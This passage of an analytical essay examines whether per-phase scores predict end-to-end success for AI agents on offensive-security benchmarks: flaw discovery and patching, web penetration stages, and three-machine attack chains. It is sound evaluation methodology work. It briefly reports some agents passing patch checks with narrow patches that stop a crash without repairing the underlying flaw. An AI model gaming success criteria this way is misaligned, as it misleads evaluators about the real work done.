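The patch-only scores also did little to distinguish the agents. Predictions that use the five-agent average of 72.9% for every agent miss by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for those based on the agents' own scores (arithmetic). The latter also rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-5.2-Codex, which did better. Five results are too few to conclude that isolated patching scores are useless, but most of the apparent accuracy here comes from the discovery rate.

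Agents also fail most often at discovery, which Shi and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports a similar pattern for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), where hints about a flaw's location raised the share of flaws that agents fixed from 39% to 94%. An evaluator with only a patching score would have known very little about how often those agents could both find and fix a flaw.

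### How the definition of success changes the comparison

The patch-only and S3 results use different success criteria. Both require a patch that stops a crash and leaves the developers' tests passing. According to the agents' instructions, the crash in the patch-only setting is the one caused by the known flaw, while in S3 it is the one the agent produced, which may come from another flaw. The two patching rates therefore cover different sets of flaws, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean the agent became better or worse at patching.

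The S4 results suggest that the sets differ a lot. Opus 4.5 passed S3 in 19.2% of runs but S4 in only 7.6%, so about 60% of its successful patches left the known crash in place. By the same calculation, the figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 78%. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the benchmark, explains that agents are never told which flaw to find and that real projects contain several. An agent can therefore complete the task as given by finding and repairing a different flaw.

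Failing S4 doesn't always mean the agent found an unrelated flaw. One underlying mistake can cause several different crashes, and a narrow patch can pass S3 by stopping only the crash the agent saw. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches merely added a check where the program crashed, without repairing the underlying mistake.

Suppose an evaluator counts only repairs of the intended flaw. The prediction for Opus 4.5 is still 20.5%, but the result is now 7.6%, which makes the agent look far worse at combining the phases even though nothing about it has changed. The prediction is wrong because it multiplies the chance of finding *any* flaw by the chance of patching *one particular* flaw.

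To be consistent, a prediction for S4 would start from the rate of finding the intended flaw. That rate could be measured with the rule used in the earlier benchmark *CyberGym* (2025), which *CyberFactory* (2026) writes out formally. The agent's input must crash the version before the maintainers' fix but not the version after it. S1 checks only the version before the fix. If Opus 4.5 patched intended flaws as often in full runs as in the patch-only setting, its S4 score implies that it found the intended flaw in about 9% of runs (arithmetic), compared with 24.9% for any flaw. Scores from the earlier benchmark can't replace this estimate, because it gives agents a description of the flaw.

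The standard for a good patch can also change the result. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real flaws. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests maintainers had written for that specific fix. Evaluators could use these tests in the patch-only setting, where they know which flaw the agent is repairing, but not always in S3, where the agent may find a flaw nobody has written a test for.

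### Newer models on the larger set

Shi and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 920 tasks from 139 projects and tested three newer models, all of which now have successors. They kept the same limits, but also ran Opus 4.6 without a cost cap. The columns below mean the same as before.

| Model and scaffold | Found a flaw (S1) | Patch-only | Predicted success | Actual success (S3) | Patched after finding a flaw (S3 ÷ S1) |
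|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 39.7 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 37.9 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 67.9 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 65.9 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 47.4 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 92 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no cost cap | 66.3 | 85.8 | 56.9 | 62.6 | 94 |

All four new predictions are too low, by 4.5 to 6.8 points, whereas four of the five earlier ones were too high. Lowering the new predictions to correct for the earlier errors would have made them less accurate. The newer agents' patch rate was about 9 to 11 points higher for flaws they had found than for flaws they were given, a difference too large to be sampling error if the tasks are independent.

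The tasks aren't fully independent, however. Five projects supply 329 of the 920 tasks (36%), and an agent might find the same long-standing flaw in several versions of one program. The models and the task set also changed at the same time, so we can't attribute the change in the error's direction to better models alone.

Pass rates remained much lower for S4 than for S3. GPT-5.4 passed S3 in 65.9% of runs but S4 in only 22.2%, so even an agent that usually finds and repairs a flaw usually doesn't repair the intended one.

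### Why patching can become easier after discovery

Agents reach the patching phase only on tasks where they have found a flaw, and those tasks are probably easier than average. For example, clear code may be easier both to search and to repair. This is the same selection effect as in the earlier example of easy and hard networks.

If this selection were the whole explanation for GPT-5.4's result, the model's patch-only success rate would be 97% on tasks where it found a flaw and 66% on the rest (calculated), which is a plausible difference. The agents attempted the same tasks in both settings, so comparing their patch-only scores on these two groups would test the explanation without new runs.

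Shi and colleagues report that agents that fail a task once overwhelmingly fail it again unless they get guidance, which is some evidence that difficulty varies greatly between tasks. Some tasks could also be easier in both phases because the flaws and their fixes are public and the model may have seen them in training. Opus 4.5 shows little sign of this, scoring 19.4% on flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 18.8% on later ones. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%, a difference that isn't statistically significant but is large enough that the test doesn't rule out a real effect.

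Other explanations besides selection are possible. The flaws that agents find themselves may be easier to repair than the ones OSS-Fuzz recorded, and an agent that can't repair one flaw may be able to look for another. Agents have also studied the program by the time they start patching, which could help them write a better patch. This would be an interaction effect, but the published rates aren't enough to distinguish it from the other explanations.

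None of this explains why Sonnet 4.5 did worse at patching after finding a flaw. If selection also gave it easier tasks, some other factor must have outweighed that advantage.

### One budget for both phases

The shared budget is a plausible cause. In the patch-only setting, an agent can spend the full $10 and 90 minutes on the patch, but in an end-to-end run it has only what remains after discovery. Some agents might find a flaw but run out of money or time before repairing it.

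Few of Sonnet 4.5's runs in Claude Code seem to have stopped halfway through a patch because the budget ran out, since a larger budget barely helped. Its S3 score was 10.4% with a $5 limit and 10.6% with a $10 limit, and increasing the time from 60 to 90 minutes made no difference. Retrying failed tasks from scratch, with a summary of the previous run and an explanation of its failure, raised the score to 15.4%, so a better approach seems to have mattered more than extra time or money.

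The budget mattered much more for the Opus models, which cost more per unit of text. Over half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 cap, and removing it raised S3 from 19.2% to 34.1%. For Opus 4.6, removing the cap raised the discovery rate from 39.7% to 66.3%, while the patching rate after discovery stayed at about 95%. The budget had usually run out before the agent found a flaw, rather than between discovery and patching.

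An evaluator who combined phase scores from one budget with end-to-end results from another could misread this effect. The prediction for Opus 4.5 with the $10 cap is 20.5%, and its success rate without the cap is 34.1%. The difference could look like evidence that finding a flaw makes patching easier, although the budget alone could account for it. Even the uncapped runs had a time limit, and Opus 4.5's score rose 10.9 points in the last half hour, compared with 9.3 points in the half hour before.

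### The same model in two scaffolds

Sonnet 4.5, the only model in the results that ran in two scaffolds, found a flaw in 18.1% of runs with Claude Code and 9.3% with OpenHands. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the scaffolds handle code. OpenHands often loads entire files, which uses up the model's budget and context window, while Claude Code searches for relevant passages and keeps a to-do list.

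Claude Code also had a higher patch-only success rate than OpenHands, at 77.4% compared with 68.9%. But in full runs, the patching rate after discovery was nearly the same in both scaffolds, at 59% and 58%, so almost all of Claude Code's end-to-end advantage came from finding more flaws. Only about 57 OpenHands runs (a calculated figure) reached patching, so a moderate difference in that phase could have gone unnoticed.

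Switching from OpenHands to Claude Code raised actual success from 5.4% to 10.6% and the composite prediction from 6.4% to 14.0%, so the gap between them grew from 1.0 to 3.4 points. A more effective scaffold can therefore make the composite prediction less accurate, because it can improve the isolated phase scores more than the complete run.

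## PentestEval: stage scores beside full attacks on the same targets

Both phase scores in CyberGym-E2E were success rates, so multiplying them at least made sense. Many phase tests produce other kinds of scores, such as how closely a model's list of weaknesses matches an expert's. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of this kind for the separate stages of a web attack, along with the success rates of complete attacks on the same targets. In the version revised in 2026, GPT-4o's stage scores multiply to about 2%, but a system that used GPT-4o to work through the same stages succeeded in 31% of its runs.

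### Twelve targets and six stages

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. PentestEval has 12 scenarios, each a deliberately vulnerable web application modeled on real incidents, and 346 tasks across the stages of an attack. Two certified penetration testers built the scenarios and confirmed that each attack worked from start to finish. Three experts then attacked every target independently, and a panel of five retested their solutions and merged them into reference answers.

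In the first of the six stages, information collection, a fixed set of standard tools gathers facts about the target and puts them in a shared description, without using a model. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the other five stages. These are the scores for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Stage | What the model has to do | What the score measures | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Plan searches for weaknesses the target may have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.39 |
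| Weakness filtering | Keep the weaknesses whose conditions the target meets | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.65 |
| Attack decision-making | Rank the weaknesses to try next | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.27 |
| Exploit generation | Write code or a command that uses a weakness | Share of exploits that have the intended effect | 0.27 |
| Exploit revision | Repair an exploit that didn't run | Share that run without errors within five tries | 0.58 |

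Each stage test starts from an ideal input, which is the experts' answer from the previous stage. Full runs also include one ideal input, because every system starts with accurate information about the target.

A full run succeeds if it reaches the last step of the experts' attack, which is usually gaining the ability to run commands on the web server. In an attack on a company network, this would only provide initial access. The benchmark therefore covers much less of an attack than a cyber range with several machines.

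### The product and the full runs

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o in every system that needed a model and ran each system three times on each scenario, for 36 runs per system.

| System | How it works | Success in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with human operators | The system suggests steps, and security experts carry them out | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | A software agent replaces the experts | 31% |
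| Sequential Modular Pipeline | The system follows the benchmark's stages in order | 31% |
| Nuclei | A scanner checks for weaknesses using templates, without a language model | 11% |
| VulnBot | Several agents with separate roles share the work | 6% |
| PentestAgent | Planning agents choose each action | 3% |

The Sequential Modular Pipeline matches the stage tests most closely because it runs the same stages and passes each one's output to the next. Multiplying the first four GPT-4o scores gives 0.39 × 0.65 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 1.8%, which is less than a tenth of the pipeline's success rate. The product leaves out exploit revision because revision gives a failed exploit another chance, and multiplying by its score would treat it as another step that every attack must pass.

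Chance is an unlikely explanation, although the sample is small. The pipeline succeeded in all three runs on three targets, in two of three on a fourth, and never on the other eight. Repeated runs on the same target mostly agreed, so 36 runs contain little more information than 12, and the standard error of the 31% success rate is about 13 percentage points (arithmetic). But if the true average success rate across a larger population of targets were 1.8%, the probability of at least one success on four or more of 12 randomly chosen targets would be less than 1% (arithmetic).

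Small changes in prompt wording don't explain the difference either. With paraphrased prompts, GPT-4o's four scores were 0.36, 0.62, 0.29 and 0.29, which multiply to 1.9% (calculated here). Refusals were also rare. In the two exploit stages, the nine models refused in 6 of 648 initial runs, and the researchers repeated those six.

A model given an expert's list should normally do better at the next stage than one using its own incomplete list, so ideal inputs should make the stage scores, and therefore their product, too high. The product is instead far too low, so something else must outweigh the advantage of ideal inputs, most likely the way the benchmark scores each stage.

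### Overlap and agreement are not probabilities

The overlap score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If the experts list ten weaknesses and the model lists eight, six of which match, there are 12 distinct weaknesses and the score is 6/12, or 0.5. The score measures how similar the lists are, so 0.5 doesn't mean that the gathering stage succeeds half the time.

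Stage scores and full-attack results can differ widely, as two scenarios show. In scenario 8, GPT-4o's gathering score was only 0.05, but the pipeline still completed the attack. In scenario 7, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.22, and found 48% of the weaknesses the experts had identified, but it and every other model missed an undocumented flaw that the attack depended on.

The pipeline also benefited in scenario 8 from going back to an earlier stage. Its first successful step revealed part of the application's source code, which pointed to another weakness that the pipeline then added to its list. A product that counts each stage once does not account for information that the system discovers partway through an attack.

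Agreement between rankings is even less like a probability. In the first version of the paper, the decision-making score was Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. An appendix to the revised version explains why a high correlation can mislead. In scenario 7, Qwen-Plus's ranking had a correlation of 0.976 with the experts' ranking, but it gave top priority to only one of the experts' three top choices. Its final score was 0.325, which equals the correlation multiplied by the overlap between the two sets of top choices. GPT-4o's score is 0.27 in both versions, so it's unclear which calculation produced it.

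With either calculation, a model can lose points for errors that don't affect the attack. If it ranks the right weakness first but all the others badly, its ranking will correlate poorly with the experts' ranking, but the next stage will still start with the right weakness.

The exploit generation score is the closest to a success rate, but its denominator is uncertain. The published formula divides working exploits by all attempts, but the text says the researchers assessed only exploits without syntax errors. The results for Qwen-Max support the text. Only 1% of its command-line exploits had valid syntax, yet its functional score for them was 95%, which is impossible if both figures are shares of all attempts. If GPT-4o's 0.27 is also a share of valid exploits, it wrote a working exploit on the first try about 18% of the time, and the product of the four stage scores falls to 1.2% (arithmetic).

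Even a clean success rate per exploit can understate or overstate the success rate per attack. It may understate it when several weaknesses lead to the same goal, because the pipeline tries all the ones it has selected, with up to five revisions for each exploit. If three independent attempts each work 27% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 61% (1 − 0.73³). The rate per exploit overstates success when an attack needs several exploits in sequence.

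The first version of the paper averaged the stage scores of all nine models and described the result, 0.41, as a mean success rate. The revised version omits this average. Averaging avoids the tiny numbers that multiplication produces, but still combines overlaps, rankings and success rates as if they measured the same thing.

### Stage scores that could be multiplied

For multiplication to make sense, each score has to be the probability that a stage passes on something the next stage can use. The benchmark's stages could be redefined like this:

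| Stage | Success means |
|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | The list contains every weakness needed for at least one working attack |
| Weakness filtering | At least one such attack is still possible with the weaknesses that remain |
| Attack decision-making | The system tries the weaknesses for such an attack, in a workable order, before it stops |
| Exploit generation and revision | The exploits for that attack work within the allowed number of revisions |

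Each run would get a yes or no at each stage. A stage's score would be the share of yes results among runs that passed the previous stages, making it a conditional phase score. Multiplying the four scores would then give the exact end-to-end success rate, as long as the evaluators counted every working attack and applied the definitions to the same runs. If the system went back to gathering after finding new evidence, the evaluators would judge the list as it stood after the last update.

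Under these definitions, GPT-4o would fail the gathering stage in scenario 7 despite finding almost half of the weaknesses the experts identified. A model that listed one sufficient weakness and twenty useless ones would pass, although its overlap score would be very low. The useless ones could still hurt its performance later, when it has to filter and rank them.

Evaluators would need to know which weaknesses are sufficient for an attack, and an expert panel can miss some. Yang and colleagues found that the models proposed no valid strategies beyond those the experts had listed, so the existing reference answers are probably complete enough for these scenarios. The researchers could apply the new definitions to records of the pipeline's 36 runs without repeating them.

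Redefining the scores wouldn't remove the problem of ideal inputs. Measuring filtering on the experts' list would show how often a model keeps a usable attack when the list is good, but the model's own list might contain the same attack among many more distractions. To predict full runs from isolated tests, evaluators would have to assume that the extra distractions make no difference, or test each stage on lists that models had produced.

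### Replacing the pipeline's work with expert answers

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each stage's output matters to the complete attack. When they replaced the weaknesses the pipeline had gathered with the experts' list, success rose from 31% to 50%. It rose to 53% when they also replaced the filtering results, and to 67% when they used expert answers for decision-making as well, which left the pipeline only to write and revise the exploits.

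These results also show what share of success remains when GPT-4o takes over a stage from the experts. For gathering, that share is 31% divided by 50%, and the same calculation works for the next two stages. All the figures in the last column are calculated from the run counts that the published averages imply, which are 11, 18, 19 and 24 successes out of 36.

| Stage | Isolated stage score | Share of success that remains when GPT-4o does the stage |
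|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Weakness filtering | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Attack decision-making | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Exploit generation and revision | 0.27 (generation only) | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The values in the last column multiply to 31% by construction, so they don't predict anything. They do show that GPT-4o's mistakes ruin far fewer attacks than the stage scores suggest. Switching from the experts' rankings to the model's own lost only about a fifth of the successes, while a decision-making score of 0.27, read as a success rate, would imply a loss of nearly three quarters.

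The exploit row provides the most direct comparison because the isolated test (27%) and the pipeline with expert answers (67%) both start from ideal inputs. Differences in the quality of earlier work therefore can't explain the gap. The isolated test scores single exploits, while the pipeline can try several weaknesses and revise its exploits. If each attempt independently had a 27% chance of success, it would take three or four attempts to reach 67%.

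The isolated scores may also point to the wrong bottleneck. Decision-making has a lower score than gathering, and Yang and colleagues call it a major bottleneck because success reached 67% once the experts supplied those decisions. But that figure includes the gains from replacing gathering and filtering first. By subtraction, replacing gathering added 19 percentage points, compared with 14 for decision-making and 3 for filtering. The gap between gathering and decision-making is only two runs, too few to establish which stage matters more. The order of the replacements could also affect the result, since the researchers never replaced decision-making alone.

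Filtering may matter little because the pipeline can easily recover from mistakes there. If the model keeps a useless weakness, the pipeline wastes an attempt and can then try the next one. Removing the only usable weakness would do far more damage, but both mistakes can lower the overlap score by the same amount.

The published counts don't quite match these averages. With expert gathering, Yang and colleagues report success in all three runs on five scenarios and in one or two of three runs on another five. That makes at least 20 successful runs out of 36, or 56%, but the stated average is 50%. The same calculation gives at least 58% and 72% for the other two variants, whose stated averages are 53% and 67%. Success rises well above 31% on either set of figures, but the exact values in the table's last column are uncertain.

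Another experiment shows how much a stage score depends on what the evaluator supplies. The models often judged each weakness separately and missed that one had to come before another. When PentestEval also gave GPT-4o the correct aim of each step, its decision-making score rose from 0.27 to 0.49, but those aims supplied part of the plan. A composite prediction that uses 0.49 would be almost twice as high as one that uses 0.27, so evaluators need to publish exactly what their ideal inputs contain.

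### A newer test with success rates for both stages

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided web attacks into two stages and measured success rates for both. The researchers tested five open-source systems, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known web vulnerabilities. Each system first had to identify the vulnerability. If it failed, the researchers gave it the correct identifier before the exploitation stage.

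Without extra help, the five systems together identified 134 of the 250 targets (54%) and exploited 142 (57%). In 51 cases, a system failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it after receiving the answer. If that count covers the same 250 attempts, as its place in the paper suggests, the systems both identified and exploited 91 targets (36%) on their own. Multiplying the 54% and 57% rates predicts 30% (the totals and percentages in this paragraph are calculated). The prediction is still too low, but the error is far smaller than in PentestEval, where the stage scores measured different things.

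The remaining error follows a pattern similar to the one in CyberGym-E2E. The systems exploited 68% of the vulnerabilities they had identified themselves and 44% of those they needed help identifying (arithmetic), although they had the correct identifier in both cases. Here too, the difference could come from easier targets or from what a system learned in the first stage.

Yu and colleagues emphasize the gap between exploitation rates of up to 90% and identification rates of around 50%, but these figures come from different conditions. The system that exploited 90% had a knowledge base with sample exploits, which also helped it identify 90% of the vulnerabilities. Without the knowledge base, it identified 54% and exploited 66%. Multiplying 90% by 50% would therefore combine an exploitation rate measured with the knowledge base and an identification rate measured without it.

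### The same model in different systems

All the full runs with a language model in PentestEval used GPT-4o, but their success rates ranged from 3% to 39%. A composite prediction based on GPT-4o's stage scores alone gives the same number for every system. However well the evaluators define those scores, the prediction can't match all the results unless it also accounts for the scaffold.

VulnBot and PentestAgent did worse than Nuclei, which has no language model, and much worse than the pipeline. Their low scores therefore don't show the limit of what GPT-4o could do on these targets. Yang and colleagues found that existing systems often went from a broad plan straight to trying exploits, without first using what they knew about the target to list its weaknesses, a step the pipeline requires. PentestGPT keeps a structured record of tasks, which may have helped it too.

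The systems also had different limits. VulnBot allowed five interactions for each of its three roles, while PentestAgent allowed 10 commands for reconnaissance and 100 for exploitation. The pipeline tried every selected weakness and revised each exploit up to five times, and PentestGPT had no fixed limit. Without a shared budget, the results can't separate the benefit of better organization from that of more attempts. PentestGPT succeeded in only three more runs with human operators than without them (14 versus 11, arithmetic).

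The ranking of the systems changed on a different set of tasks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with PentestEval, ran three of the same systems with GPT-4o on 104 web security tasks. VulnBot completed 39% of them, PentestAgent 34% and PentestGPT 27%. PentestGPT, the best of the three in PentestEval, came last here, while VulnBot again beat PentestAgent.

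Deng and colleagues used the best of three trials, whereas PentestEval averages three runs, but this difference doesn't explain PentestGPT's fall from first to last. If one success in three were enough in PentestEval, PentestGPT would have solved six of the 12 scenarios, VulnBot at most two and PentestAgent one. The tasks may partly explain the fall, since those in the newer study usually take one to three steps. Using a scaffold's measured effect on one benchmark to correct a prediction for another could therefore make the prediction worse.

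The success levels in PentestEval are now mostly out of date, because the models it tested date from 2023 to 2025. In tests by Deng and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the range across five existing systems from 27–39% to 40–49%. Their new system reached 91% with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 61% for the best older system. Higher scores still wouldn't make PentestEval's overlap measure suitable for multiplication, because a newer model could match 90% of the experts' list and miss the one weakness that an attack needs.

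## RangeBench: the same attack chain measured at one, two and three machines

A complete attack in PentestEval usually ends when the system controls one web server. RangeBench, a benchmark from August 2026, continues through a chain of three vulnerable machines. It measures how often agents break into the first machine, the first two, and all three. An automated system called RangeFactory generated the networks by joining vulnerabilities that an agent had already exploited individually. The construction records therefore show what can go wrong in combining parts that each work alone.

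### Joining vulnerabilities that already work alone

RangeFactory started from 257 small software environments, each with one publicly known vulnerability. An agent given public material on reproducing the vulnerability attacked each environment, and a hidden check tested whether it had succeeded. This left 239 usable environments, as the other 18 had missing files or gave unstable results. After each success, an agent tested what the attack had made possible, such as running commands, reading files or reaching another network.

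The test results determine which vulnerabilities can follow one another in a chain. A capability dependency is something a later attack needs and an earlier one must provide. For example, if breaking into the first machine only lets an intruder read its files, the intruder can't carry out a second attack that must send traffic from that machine. This problem can go unnoticed in a phase test, because the evaluator supplies whatever access the second phase needs.

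A runtime dependency is a condition that must hold for an attack to keep working inside the combined network. RangeFactory can check some of these conditions in advance, such as whether the network's rules allow the necessary traffic. Others appear only when all the parts run together. In the developers' fictional example, the second attack relies on a software behavior that caused no problems when the target ran alone but conflicts with the route through the first machine.

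The developers compared four ways of choosing which vulnerabilities to join, with 200 proposed networks for each. All four drew on the same library of exploitable parts.

| How RangeFactory chose the parts | Network deployed correctly | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions of the vulnerabilities and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
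| By tested capabilities and known runtime conditions | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Almost all the random combinations deployed correctly, but only one in 25 supported an attack the agent could complete. An evaluator who knew only that each part was exploitable could not have predicted this.

To create RangeBench, RangeFactory screened 23,789 combinations and rejected 92% of them before deployment. It built the remaining 1,840 networks, and an agent with instructions for each vulnerability completed attacks on 1,148 of them (62.4%). Those 1,148 networks make up the benchmark.

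Of the 200 networks in the last row of the table, 190 deployed correctly, and the guided agent completed 89 attacks on its first attempt. The developers attributed 77 of the 101 failures to the agent's execution, and the other 24 were conflicts created by the combination. A second component then diagnosed the execution failures and passed the diagnoses to the agent. This led to another 31 completed attacks, bringing the total to 120 of 200, the 60% in the table.

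The 24 conflicts are interaction effects in the strict sense, because each involved a vulnerability that worked alone but failed after a particular predecessor. A better agent wouldn't necessarily help. When RangeFactory built another batch without a record of these conflicts, 21 of the 24 recurred, compared with eight when it used the record.

The 77 execution failures are harder to interpret. An agent had exploited every part, but one success doesn't establish a success rate, so it doesn't justify giving each part a phase score of 100% and concluding that combining them eliminated more than half of the successes. Without the 24 conflicts, the agent completed 89 of 166 attacks on the first attempt, or 54%. An agent that succeeded on each vulnerability 81% of the time would do equally well even if combining the vulnerabilities made them no harder to exploit (arithmetic). Some of these failures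 do look like ordinary unreliability, since the agent completed 14 of the 77 attacks when given 100 extra turns without any diagnosis.

### Success on the first, second and third machine

Each RangeBench network has three vulnerable machines. The agent can reach the second only through the first, and the third only through the second. Hidden checkpoints on the machines record how far the agent gets.

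RangeBench has 287 attack chains, each in four networks of different sizes. The developers tested three models from different Chinese companies (Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and GPT-5.6-Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). All four used the same scaffold and had up to 300 turns and one hour per run. In the main test, the agents received a network map, the necessary credentials and the catalogue number of each vulnerability, but no instructions for exploiting it.

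The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns are arithmetic, as are the second-machine rates for every model except Kimi-K3.

| Model | First machine | First two | All three | Second, given first | Third, given second | First-machine rate cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 55.7 | 87 | 87 | 40.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 41.2 | 79 | 83 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 77 | 81 | 19.3 |
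| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 70 | 76 | 8.7 |

The missing second-machine rates can be calculated from the published average progress along the chain. With three machines, average progress is the sum of the three success rates divided by three, so multiplying it by three and subtracting the two known rates gives the missing one. For Kimi-K3, this method gives 64.3%, close to the published 64.2%.

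If an evaluator knew only how often each agent broke into the first machine, and assumed that the other two were equally difficult and independent, the composite prediction would be the entry rate cubed. For Kimi-K3 that is 40.2%, but the agent completed 55.7% of the attacks. The predictions for the other models are also too low, by 15 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Luna's completion rate was 2.7 times the predicted rate.

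These gaps are too large to be sampling error. Even if we count the four networks built on each chain as one observation, the standard error of each gap is at most about 3 points (arithmetic). This assumes the chains are independent, which is only approximately true because each vulnerability appears in about four places on average.

Among runs that broke into the first machine, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to complete the attack. RangeBench emphasizes this result, which it calls a sustained-compromise gap. The gap combines the chances of failing on either of two more machines, so it doesn't show that agents are worse at the later stages. If each model had been as likely to fail on each of those machines as on the first, the gap would have been 45.5% for Kimi-K3 and 80% for GPT-5.6-Luna (our calculation).

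Many agents that get past the first machine don't finish, but each later machine stops a smaller share of the agents that reach it than the first does. Most failed runs never got past the first machine, from 59% of Kimi-K3's failures to 73% of GPT-5.6-Luna's (arithmetic). For each of the four models, 18% to 22% of all runs got past the first machine but failed later, so the large differences in end-to-end success come mainly from the first machine.

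An evaluator deciding what to improve or defend could draw the wrong conclusion from either figure alone. Once GPT-5.6-Luna gets through the first machine, it has a 53% chance of completing the remaining two, which is higher than its chance of getting through the first. An evaluator who saw only the 47% failure rate after entry might think the model mainly has trouble sustaining an attack.

### Why the later conditional scores are higher

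One possible reason is that failures share a cause. RangeBench counts refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures, so a refusal at the start of a run lowers only the first machine's score, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses one run in five.

Kimi-K3's results fit this pattern almost exactly. If 15% of its runs were blocked from the start, and the others succeeded on each machine 87% of the time, it would reach the three objectives in about 74%, 64% and 56% of runs. The fit doesn't show that 15% of runs were blocked, because the developers give no separate count of refusals and a group of very difficult networks would produce the same results.

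Refusals may matter most for GPT-5.6-Luna. OpenAI says it treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and scans certain conversations to block unsafe output. Luna also seems to have stopped early more often than the other models. Its median run used 86 tool calls and lasted 27 minutes, while the other models' medians were 138 to 152 calls and at least 44 minutes. But a model can also stop early because it has nothing left to try, and only the run records could show which happened.

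The comparison depends on how evaluators count refusals. *AgentCyberRange* excluded 12 refused runs by Claude Opus 4.7 from its success rates, whereas RangeBench would have counted them as failures. If GPT-5.6-Luna had refused in a fifth of its runs before reaching the first objective (a hypothetical figure), excluding those runs would raise its entry rate to 55% and its end-to-end success rate to 29%. Cubing the new entry rate gives a predicted end-to-end rate of 17%, so the agent would do 1.7 times as well as predicted instead of 2.7 times.

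Any other factor that makes a whole run easier or harder has the same effect, as the mix of easy and hard networks did earlier. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the equivalent result for repeated trials and treats the gap between the actual and multiplied rates as a sign of hidden variation.

For this explanation to hold, some runs would have to be nearly certain to fail and others nearly certain to succeed. If each run has the same probability of success on all three machines, the variance of that probability across runs is the published two-machine success rate minus the square of the published entry rate. For Kimi-K3 this is 0.642 − 0.738², or about 0.097, a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The same calculation gives standard deviations of 32 to 34 points for the other models.

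Differences between individual vulnerabilities raise whole-attack success only when easy vulnerabilities tend to appear in the same chain, so they wouldn't produce this pattern by themselves. If RangeFactory had matched vulnerabilities at random, an easy first vulnerability might be followed by a hard second one, and the differences would balance out across chains.

RangeBench names every vulnerability, and the models may remember some of these public flaws from training, which would make particular machines easier. But knowing one flaw helps with the whole chain only if the model is also likely to know the other two, perhaps because they affect similar products or attracted attention at the same time. Otherwise, familiarity could raise all the scores without making the cubed prediction too low.

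The second and third vulnerabilities may also be easier than the first. RangeFactory doesn't assign positions at random, because each vulnerability has to fit what comes before and after it. An attack on the first machine must provide a way to reach the second, while the last attack doesn't have to open a path to another machine. The developers point out that a harder entrance can't explain the decline in success along the chain, since they measured all three depths in the same runs. But those runs don't show whether the later machines would be easier if tested separately.

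Finally, agents may benefit from what they learned on the first machine, but the higher conditional scores don't rule out some loss of performance as the attack gets longer.

### The missing isolated scores

To distinguish these explanations, evaluators would need to test each later vulnerability separately with the same agent and scaffold, supplying an ideal input in place of the earlier break-ins. The developers did not perform these runs, but they acknowledge that the runs are needed to separate the difficulty of the later vulnerabilities from the effort of maintaining a long attack.

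Without isolated runs on the second and third vulnerabilities, the comparison can't establish whether a proper composite prediction would be too high or too low. Suppose Kimi-K3 scored 87% on each of them in isolation. Multiplying those scores by its entry rate would predict 56%, which matches the result. If it scored 95% on each, the prediction would be 67%, and the agent would have done worse than predicted. RangeBench does show that the first machine's score is a poor substitute for scores on the other two.

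A design like that of *CyberPersistBench* (2026) could fill this gap. The benchmark tests whether an agent can keep its access to a network, starting from a foothold the evaluator supplies. The agent sets up a harmless test program on designated machines, and the evaluator then removes the original access, restarts parts of the system and checks whether the program still responds. GLM-5.2, which also appears in RangeBench, completed one such task on two machines without active defenses. CyberPersistBench scores can't replace the missing ones, because keeping access is a different phase from breaking into the next machine.

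The existing RangeBench results might allow a partial check. The 287 chains contain 861 positions but only 213 different vulnerabilities. When a vulnerability is at the entrance to one chain and on the second or third machine of another, its success rate at the entrance could substitute for an isolated score. Researchers could then predict each chain's result separately and average the predictions, instead of assuming that every machine is as difficult as the average entrance. The substitute is imperfect because even the first machine sits in a larger network, but it would remove some of the uncertainty about difficulty.

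Repeated runs could help with the other part of the problem. Cubing the entry rate is a simple version of an idea in Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, and that researchers could measure departures from this baseline. In RangeBench, Kimi-K3's failure rate falls from 26% on the first machine to 13% on each of the next two.

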